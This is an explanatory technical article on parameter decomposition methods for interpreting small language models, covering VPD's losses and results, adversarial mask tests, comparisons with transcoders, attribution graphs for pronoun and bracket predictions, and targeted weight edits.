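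Let $s_c = \sum_{b,t} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$ be a subcomponent's total importance over the $B$ passages and $T$ positions in a batch. The total loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
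|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | $\max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\big(f(x_b \mid W), f(x_b \mid W'_b(r))\big)$ | The original output under the worst masks found |
| Random | The same divergence, with $r$ drawn uniformly | The original output under typical masks |
| Importance | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c$ | Few important subcomponents at each position |
| Frequency | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ | Separate subcomponents for separate roles |
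| Remainder | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_l\sum_{i,j} (\Delta^l_{i,j})^2$ | Subcomponents that sum to the original matrices |

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, $W'_b(r)$ are the masked matrices, and $N$ is the number of weights. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Small values come closer to counting the important pieces but make optimisation harder, so training starts with a larger one.

The frequency penalty is new, and it discourages unrelated mechanisms from sharing one rank-one matrix. Braun and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the incoming signal was positive and another when it was negative. The importance penalty does not discourage this sharing. If two mechanisms are each needed at 100 positions, with no overlap, the total importance is 200 whether or not they share a subcomponent. The frequency term is $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ for one shared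 subcomponent and $2 \times 100 \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$ for two separate ones, so separating them lowers the penalty. The researchers chose this formula largely by trial and error and do not claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

### Results on the 67-million-parameter model

Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were "alive" at the end, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. An average of 205 had nonzero importance at each position, or 2.1% of those alive. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so this is a large simplification.

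The rule for choosing the 205 is complex, however. The importance function is an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices, at earlier and later positions. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

Braun and colleagues tested how much of the model the subcomponents capture by leaving out the remainders and measuring the loss on held-out text. They also report what share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

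| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

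The two measures give quite different impressions because a model improves slowly late in training. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23, so the correct next token typically gets about a fifth less probability, but the original model reached that loss after less than an eighth of its training. Braun and colleagues compare their results with a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

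They could have made the scores for important subcomponents nearly perfect by training directly on those scores. They chose not to, because a decomposition can achieve such scores without capturing any more of the model's computation, as the look-up table illustrates.

The number of subcomponents in use hardly depended on how many the researchers supplied. They trained versions with half, one, two and four times the original number, and each had between 6,500 and 7,000 "alive" subcomponents, defined more strictly here as those active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting when it has spare capacity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had reported needless splitting when the importance penalty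 was too strong, but Braun and colleagues traced most of it to masks that could fall slightly below zero, and corrected this in VPD.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. Braun and colleagues found that 57.0% of features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But separate VPD runs generally produce rather different subcomponents, so many may have had no close match at all.

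The researchers also tested whether each subcomponent responds to a recognisable kind of text. They gave a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided importances below 0.1 were ignored.

### Attention roles that span several heads

A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can contain weights from all six heads in a layer, so VPD can find roles that several heads share. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ in head $h$ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

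$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{i-j}\,U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j).$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two subcomponents respond to the text. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance between the positions, which the matrix $R_{i-j}$ represents.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. Braun and colleagues traced this to one query subcomponent, important at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent, important at 99.8%, which interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This ablation result is much stronger evidence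 that the subcomponent plays the same role in several heads than its having weights in them.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Some heads use this pair to attend to nearby boundaries, and one head can attend to boundaries many tokens back.

In a third, more specialised role, three subcomponents together seem to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", mostly in one attention head and less in a second. One is a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". The detection is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

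VPD might have trouble with mechanisms that are always in use, because it rewards pieces that are seldom important. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the authors' forum announcement, and suggested that some of the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active on many tokens. One of the authors replied that VPD found the previous-token pair even though it is important almost everywhere, but conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were used at every position.

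### How the decomposition fails under stronger attacks

To evaluate the finished decomposition, Braun and colleagues started a new adversary on each batch and gave it many more steps than in training.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the model could still write text that made some sense. After 160, its predictions were far worse than giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The adversary ablated only what the importance function had marked as safe to ablate. Adversarial training therefore makes damaging combinations harder to find, but many remain.

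However, complete robustness may be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't need still add small amounts of interference. Suppose 10,000 of these idle circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Their combined effect is typically about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes only the negative half leaves a total of about 5. To pass such a test, a decomposition would have to mark thousands of idle circuits as important, and it would no longer be a useful summary.

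Other research gives some reason to expect this kind of interference in real models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features that never occur together can still have large weights between them, because all features pass through the same low-dimensional residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens.

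Braun and colleagues required the adversary to use the same sources for all 128 passages in an evaluation batch, to make it harder to exploit noise. They reason that a researcher who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would ablate the same pieces on every input. Those pieces would be unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if they did, the damage would be limited to that text. They suggest that a decomposition should be robust to ablations that people might want to perform, but they don't know how many attack steps this corresponds to.

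The argument is only a partial defense of the results in the table. Since the masks were shared across passages, the collapse after 160 steps can't be due to separate tuning for each passage. But with tens of thousands of sources to adjust, the adversary could still have fitted peculiarities of those 128 passages, and testing the same masks on new text would help show whether it did. Braun and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable. They also say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough to let researchers combine explanations of single inputs, and combining them was the main reason for requiring mechanistic faithfulness.

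The test may also be too strict because VPD represents a rank-two mechanism as two subcomponents and lets the adversary ablate one without the other. Grouping the subcomponents before training the masks would prevent this, but VPD groups them only afterwards.

### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the important VPD subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD at any given level of sparsity, whether they counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP layer or active parameters.

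This comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. Some received the original model's activations as input, some received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, and some replaced only one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders that each imitate one layer.

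| Method | Tested with earlier errors | Tested on original activations | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |

VPD lost its lead when transcoders were tested under their training conditions, and the best transcoders clearly beat it in two of the three tests. But most of them performed very badly under other conditions. Braun and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors from earlier layers had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of imitating each MLP layer. VPD's consistency is evidence that its subcomponents correspond more closely to what the layers do, but it does not show that VPD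 gives the most accurate sparse description of an MLP layer.

The transcoders also trained on far fewer tokens, 500 million compared with about 13 billion for the main VPD run. Longer training might have improved them, so even the matched comparison doesn't fully isolate the difference between the methods.

### Agreement between training runs

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms, repeated runs of VPD should find it. Braun and colleagues ran the decomposition with different random seeds, matched each subcomponent's vectors to the most similar ones in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

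| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. It is lower for whole rank-one matrices because they match only if both directions do. Agreement across seeds is slightly higher for VPD than for transcoders with a similar training objective, but much lower than for transcoders trained in the usual way.

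Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, but the runs could also differ because some of their decompositions are wrong. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* mentions a related worry that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective instead of the model's computation. Finding that ablating corresponding groups of subcomponents changes the same behaviours across runs would be more informative than finding similar vectors.

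### A test by another group

In their May 2026 announcement, the authors called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to be applied at scale to models people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September by researchers at the University of Florida, gives some reason to doubt this. The Florida researchers ran VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD learns a single set of features that both describes the model's activations and determines which weight components are active.

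When VPD and ASPD were each applied to an MLP matrix in the middle of Gemma, a language model identified the odd passage out for 62% of ASPD's components but only 20% of VPD's, which is no better than chance. VPD's components were also more redundant. The average overlap between the tokens on which two components were active was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD.

The Florida researchers attribute VPD's difficulty to its reliance on the final output, because in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers before it reaches the matrix under study. When they added a loss that rewards reproducing the matrix's own output, VPD's components became easier to interpret and less redundant, though still not as good as ASPD's. This improvement supports their explanation.

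The result is less conclusive about VPD's limits, because the tests came from the developers of a competing method, and Braun and colleagues warn that a new model usually requires retuning the importance penalty and the learning rates. ASPD also omits VPD's losses for independent ablations, after the Florida researchers found that they had mixed or negative effects. Its components may therefore be easier to interpret even if they cannot be removed in arbitrary combinations, so the comparison does not show which method is more mechanistically faithful.

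## Tracing and editing circuits made of weight components

The princess model uses hundreds of subcomponents even on a short prompt. Most have little effect on any one prediction, because the importance function has to preserve the model's probabilities for every token at every position. To explain why "her" is likely after "The princess lost", *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) first finds the subcomponents that this probability depends on, then estimates how strongly they influence one another.

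### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The procedure for one prediction is:

1. Run the trained importance function on the prompt and list the subcomponents whose importance is above 0 at each position.
2. Leave the subcomponents themselves unchanged, but train a new importance value for each one on the list, starting from its old value. The loss is $-\log p(\text{her})$ after "lost", measured under both random and adversarial masks, plus a penalty on importance.
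3. Drop every subcomponent whose new importance falls to 0. The rest become the nodes of a graph.
4. Compute an attribution for each pair of nodes in which one can feed the other.

In the original training, the adversary had to reuse its masks on many passages, which made it harder to exploit noise. This isn't possible with a single prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the subcomponents listed in step 1, and they mask all the others at random.

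The attributions in step 4 come from gradients. A subcomponent's activation is $a_c = V_c \cdot \varphi$, where $V_c$ is its read direction and $\varphi$ is the activation vector entering its matrix. The attribution from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'},$$

where $g_{c'}$ is the source's importance. The star means that gradients cannot flow through any subcomponent except the source, so the result covers only direct effects.

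The earlier network with $h = x$, $k = 2h + x$ and $y = h + 2k$ shows why this matters. When $x$ is 1, $h$ is 1, $k$ is 3 and $y$ is 7. The ordinary gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 5, of which 4 passes through $k$, so stopping the gradient at $k$ leaves 1. If both units have an importance of 1, the attributions into $y$ are 1 from $h$ and 6 from $k$. These add up to 7, the value of $y$, whereas the effects of patching the two units separately added up to 11.

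Unlike attribution patching, this formula uses the source's whole activation, which amounts to comparing it with zero, so the researcher doesn't need a corrupted prompt. The graph can therefore include subcomponents that a comparison of the princess and prince prompts would miss because they do the same thing on both.

Like other gradient estimates, these attributions can be far too small when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. The graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

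Working out those functions will be easier if few subcomponents feed the same neurons at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured this overlap in the MLP layers. Most pairs of subcomponents overlapped little, but a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others. The second layer had so many interactions that they suspect its decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

### How the model arrives at "her"

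The graph for "her" has 150 subcomponents. Its two strongest positive attributions to the output come from separate pathways.

One pathway, which carries gender, starts in the first layer's MLP, where a subcomponent reads the embedding of "princess" and feeds another that responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated text, much of it scientific. In the fourth layer, an attention value subcomponent reads the result, and an output subcomponent adds it to the residual stream at "lost", where it raises the logit of "her". The query and key subcomponents are important at almost every position, so the gender information seems to travel through the model's general attention to the previous token. Ablating the output subcomponent in the otherwise intact model changes the top prediction to "his".

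The other pathway starts from "lost". Several subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to verbs, and they feed a pair in the third layer's MLP that makes a pronoun more likely. One of the pair uses context to detect verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on "do" and the first "like", but not the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues then pruned the graph again, using only the importance values as masks instead of random or adversarial ones. This left six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the two pathways. The table shows the probability of the model's own answer under each kind of mask.

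| Graph | Subcomponents | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", pruned with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", pruned without one | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", pruned with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The whole model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which is lower than the six subcomponents give it alone. The six even produce "her" after "The lady lost", although random masks lower its probability there to 0.275. But if an adversary can choose which of the discarded subcomponents stay on, the probability of "her" falls to nearly zero. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the pathways that raise the probability of other words. Switching off the other subcomponents removes those pathways too, which hides the need to suppress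 them.

The 150-piece graph is much more robust, but its fall to 0.443 shows that it is still incomplete. The adversary explains only part of the difference in size between the two graphs, because Bushnaq and colleagues also used a stronger penalty on importance for the six-piece graph (1.0, compared with 0.09 for the larger one), and a stronger penalty leaves fewer subcomponents.

They regard a score above the model's own as another sign that a small graph is unfaithful. The 150-piece graph would also fail by that standard, since it reaches 1.000 when its importance values are used as masks. The loss rewards any increase in the probability of "her", so overshooting doesn't distinguish the two graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss, the KL divergence from the model's own predictions at that position, which would penalise a graph for exceeding the model's score of 0.586.

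The graph for "his" after "The prince lost" shares 95 subcomponents, at the same positions, with the graph for "her". They include the verb pathway but not the female-gender pathway. Pruning without an adversary again leaves six subcomponents. Four of them carry information forward from "prince", and these respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise.

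In support, they report that the model completes the princess prompt with "his" when it runs on only these six subcomponents. This is weak evidence because that run leaves out the pathway that could have produced "her". The earlier ablation is more convincing because removing one subcomponent from the intact model made "his" the top prediction.

### Closing a bracket

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning with an adversary left 158 subcomponents, compared with 14 without one. The penalty was only twice as strong for the smaller graph, so this comparison is fairer than the one for "her".

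The larger graph contains attention subcomponents in the second, third and fourth layers that bring information about "<" to the position of "v". These layers work partly in series, because information that arrives in the second layer helps trigger a search for an opening bracket in the third.

Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the intact model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from the 158-piece graph. The probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the intact model's result, but stayed at about 1.000 with importance values as masks. A researcher relying on importance values alone would therefore conclude that the second layer's attention doesn't matter, and the pathways Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the 14-piece graph bypass it.

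This ablation may have disrupted the model generally as well as deleting information about the bracket, since the top prediction afterwards was the end-of-document marker, at only 5.6%. Removing the third layer's attention outputs had a more specific effect: the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer distinguished between kinds, and the probability of ")" rose from 7.9% to 27.9%.

### The charge against mask-based circuits

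Based on these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem is likely wherever researchers find a circuit by masking without an adversary. They say a large fraction of the literature uses this approach. In *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, they write more cautiously that the results cast "some doubt" on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

The argument applies most directly to the learned masks described earlier. Training such a mask means searching a huge number of subsets for one that gives the right output. Some of those subsets may succeed only because the parts they leave out would have cancelled one another.

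Separate evidence comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a post that re-examines the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Its author trained two-layer transformers with sparse weights on simple stories, pruned them with nearly the same algorithm, and found several failures:

- The author invented a nonsense task in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The model had never learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
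- In one pronoun circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the original model it attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes changed roles. One detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.
- In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The author pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful runs found this wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those sentences.

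The wrong rule is particularly good evidence because it involves no adversary, and the original model's behaviour differs from the circuit's prediction on ordinary sentences. The nonsense task shows that a small, accurate circuit can exist for a behaviour the model doesn't have, though it is somewhat reassuring that this circuit needed three times as many nodes.

These failures may be worse than those in the original study because the author replaced masked activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The author suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also had evidence besides the pruned model's score, since they used their bracket-counting circuit to predict errors that the full model then made.

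The princess result supports a narrower conclusion than Bushnaq and colleagues draw. The six-piece graph gives the right answer when all the other subcomponents are off, and the model gives it when they are all on. Random masks in between also work. The graph fails only under combinations chosen to make it fail, and no ordinary prompt puts the model in such a state. The adversarial test refutes the claim that the remaining subcomponents are idle, but not the weaker claim that these six can produce "her". It also gives a reason not to use the six to predict the effects of editing other parts of the model. The six weren't arbitrary, as nearly the same ones head the two main pathways in the larger graph.

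Noise could also explain part of the collapse. The fall from 0.895 to 0.0005 is a change of about 9.7 in the log-odds of "her". At the average of 205 subcomponents per position, the three words of the prompt would use about 600. If each discarded subcomponent moved the log-odds by only 0.03, half of them up and half down, keeping them all would typically change the log-odds by less than 1. An adversary that kept only the harmful half would change them by about 9. Restricting the adversary to subcomponents that are active on the prompt limits this problem but does not eliminate it. In a comment on the post about sparse circuits, one of the developers of parameter decomposition acknowledges that an unrestricted adversary can break faithful circuits in this way.

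The comparison also favours the 150-piece graph, because Bushnaq and colleagues trained it against the same kind of four-step attack they used to test it. They don't report how the graph performs under longer attacks, which defeat the decomposition as a whole.

They also did not test any circuit that another group had published. Their masks fit a single prompt, while most published masks have to work on many prompts at once, which makes accidental cancellation harder, though the sparse-circuit results show that it can still happen. A direct test would take a published circuit, let an adversary choose one set of discarded parts to restore, and measure the damage on new prompts. Until someone runs this test, the evidence is enough to conclude that a high score under a trained mask does not prove a circuit is complete, but not enough to dismiss published findings about the parts a circuit includes.

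### Decomposing only what one kind of text needs

All these graphs depend on decomposing the entire model, which takes a lot of compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* had avoided this by decomposing GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, but that leaves much of each subcomponent undetermined. Suppose a researcher decomposes the earlier network, which has three features in two dimensions, using inputs that contain only the first feature. A subcomponent has to handle the first column of the matrix correctly, but its entries in the other columns always multiply zero, so they could be anything. Removing the subcomponent later would have unpredictable effects on the other two features.

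*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which Vigouroux and Sharkey published in July 2026, solves this by training on two streams of data. The target stream contains the text to be explained, and the other contains ordinary training text. Each matrix is replaced with

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top\Big).$$

The last term is a catch-all component that holds everything the subcomponents don't, and the $m$'s are masks.

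| | Target text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all component | The adversary can remove any fraction of it | Always fully on |
| Unimportant subcomponents | The adversary can remove any fraction of each | Random masks |
| Penalty on importance | Normal | Doubled |

On target text, the method can't rely on the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to contain what the model needs there. On other text, the method can use the catch-all without penalty but is penalized for important subcomponents. Mechanisms that the model never uses on target text therefore end up in the catch-all. The penalty also discourages unnecessary effects of the subcomponents on other text.

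Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the method on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. When they targeted three of the inputs, it found exactly the three components for those inputs, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

They then applied it to the princess model with only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". These lines load Python libraries that programmers conventionally abbreviate to "np" and "pd". The method found 77 subcomponents. When the researchers decomposed the model for each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match in at least one of the results, including 32 that both prompts seemed to use. Two runs with different random seeds also agreed well, though less so on the write directions of the query and key matrices.

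The same two prompts use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, compared with 77 in the targeted one. The 77 are not a subset of the 1,708. One reason the targeted decomposition uses fewer is that it can merge mechanisms that always act together in the target text. The level of detail in each result therefore depends on the prompts the researcher chose.

A larger experiment targeted CSS, the language used to style web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents, while the full decomposition had 9,972. On CSS, a model built from the 1,638 alone stayed fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. That is still a noticeable loss, not far below the 0.83 that the full decomposition reached under a 20-step attack. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat a single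 word, such as "the" in English.

The model also uses many of these subcomponents for other kinds of text, so deleting them all would harm more than its predictions on CSS. But some are surprisingly specific. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and subtracting it from the model worsened predictions on CSS while leaving those on other languages unchanged.

### Erasing and swapping two completions

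Vigouroux and Sharkey also targeted the two import lines in a 12-block transformer with 85 million parameters outside the embedding, about three times as many as in the princess model. They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both.

Ablating the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. This precision depended on the second stream and the catch-all. Without them, decomposing the model on the two lines alone produced only subcomponents with heavy side effects.

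Next they tried to swap the completions. They chose two pairs of subcomponents, one in a late attention layer and one in the MLP layer of the same block. In each pair, one subcomponent was specific to "numpy" and the other to "pandas". They swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaled them to account for differences in activation, and left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside realistic code. Most other predictions barely changed, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

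The swap is better evidence of where the model stores these completions than most successful edits would be. The researchers predicted its result from the subcomponents' supposed roles and did not train the edit to achieve it. They also say they tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many failures.

They caution that two short, memorised phrases are an easy target, and that editing knowledge about the world will probably take more work. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

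Redundancy is a more basic problem. The penalty on importance can leave a backup mechanism in the catch-all, so deleting the visible mechanism may not erase the knowledge. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for backups by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once with only the active subcomponents present. If ablation does little harm in the full model but much more in the reduced one, something in the discarded part was probably compensating.

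They checked this test on a toy transformer they had trained to copy a number in two redundant ways, and the test showed that the decomposition had missed many subcomponents. They found no such omissions for the import lines but some signs of them for CSS. The test can detect only backups that compensate almost completely, so it provides no evidence about most subcomponents.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

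Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the princess model directly. They wanted it to complete every text emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the ":". Changing how the model treats every ":" would not work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, with write direction $U$ and read direction $V$, and changed its matrix to

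$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) V^\top.$$

This replaces the old write direction with $-\alpha u_o / \lVert u_o \rVert$, where $u_o$ is the unembedding direction for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the edit add a positive amount of $u_o$ to the residual stream.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix (the standard technique is called LoRA). They trained these to predict "o" after the emoticon's first character and to leave the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. They then compared the side effects of the edits at a given probability of "o":

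| Adapter's training examples | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| 947 | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore gave a better edit. Bushnaq and colleagues also picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents, so the manual edit may do worse on other tasks. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and it ignored how the fourth layer would respond to the change. They think the approach is most promising when labelled examples are scarce or people need to understand the edit.

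The adapters weren't fully independent of the decomposition, since Bushnaq and colleagues selected the training examples by finding tokens on which the chosen subcomponent was important. The adapters then outperformed the manual edit, so supplying labelled training data may be a practical use for the decomposition.

A later post, *Exploration Fine Tuning With Parameter Decomposition*, describes an even smaller change to a model with 67 million parameters. Tuning one number, the strength of a single subcomponent related to German, destroyed the model's ability to predict German text. Adding a fixed steering vector to the activations would affect every input, whereas rescaling a subcomponent affects only inputs that activate it.

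## Whether parameter decomposition can replace circuit discovery

In the editing experiments, researchers change one subcomponent and observe the output, much as earlier researchers did with attention heads. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes its approach in similar terms, as "a method for finding a good set of causal mediators". If that is right, decomposition might make a separate search for circuits unnecessary, or it might just supply better units to search over.

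### Subcomponents as causal mediators

A mediator takes different values on different prompts, but a network's weights are always the same. What varies is the signal that passes through them. A subcomponent with read direction $V$ and write direction $U$ responds to an input $x$ by adding $(V\cdot x)\,U$ to its matrix's output. The number $V\cdot x$ is its activation, and multiplying the subcomponent by a mask $m$ has the same effect as multiplying its activation by $m$:

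$$(m\,UV^\top)\,x = \big(m\,(V\cdot x)\big)\,U.$$

Each mask is therefore an intervention on a mediator. The importance function learns which mediators the network can do without on each input, while the rest of training adjusts the mediators so that few are needed at a time.

Masking a subcomponent is a narrower intervention than patching a direction in the residual stream. Removing the gender direction from the stream would affect every later layer that uses it, but masking one subcomponent changes only how a single matrix uses it. Masking is therefore more like patching an edge than a node in a computational graph.

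Braun and colleagues compare attribution-based decomposition with circuit discovery in their 2025 paper. Circuit researchers usually take heads, neurons or MLP layers as their units, or learn features within single layers, while a parameter component can span several layers. Circuit researchers measure complexity by counting nodes or edges, and the decomposition method uses the rank of the matrices instead. Circuit discovery also reduces each connection to one number, whereas a component contains the weights that perform the computation. Circuits built from parameter components do not yet have this last advantage, since the graphs in the princess study also have one number per edge.

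Causal importance also differs from an indirect effect, and a subcomponent can have either without the other. A subcomponent that does the same necessary job on the princess and prince prompts has an importance of 1, but patching in its value from the other prompt changes nothing. A subcomponent that responds only to male subjects has an activation of zero on the princess prompt. Its importance there is 0, because a mask can only weaken a signal that is present, but patching in its value from the prince prompt might turn "her" into "his".

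A subcomponent can also be causally important without the output depending on it in the sense that Lewis and Mueller discuss, because self-repair may preserve the output after the subcomponent is removed. Causal importance shows what a decomposition has to keep on one input. A researcher who wants to know what made the output differ from that on another input still has to compare the two runs by patching.

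### Learning the units instead of choosing them

A circuit search can't find a mechanism whose boundaries don't match those of the units it starts with. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* criticizes standard causal models for a related reason. They require the researcher to pick the variables first, although nobody knows the meaningful variables in a language model. Parameter decomposition learns these variables. In the princess study, Braun and colleagues argue that it also assumes less than transcoders do. A transcoder is a different kind of network from the layer it replaces, and can compute things that the layer could not. Parameter components are another way of writing the original weights, so any combination of them is a network that the original architecture could implement.

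Using rank-one pieces of single matrices as the unit of decomposition is still a choice, however. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an informal explanation of the method, gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as an angle in a plane and computes "three hours later" by rotating the angle by 45 degrees. A rotation in a plane has rank two, so the method has to split it into two subcomponents. There are infinitely many equally good ways to do this, and neither subcomponent means anything alone.

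Researchers therefore have to group the subcomponents afterwards, which requires further assumptions. Braun and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position. They acknowledge that this would miss the link between an induction head's query and key, which may never take part in the same computation at the same position. Their earlier method learned whole components directly, but it was still biased towards computations within one layer, because spreading the same computation over two layers can raise its total rank.

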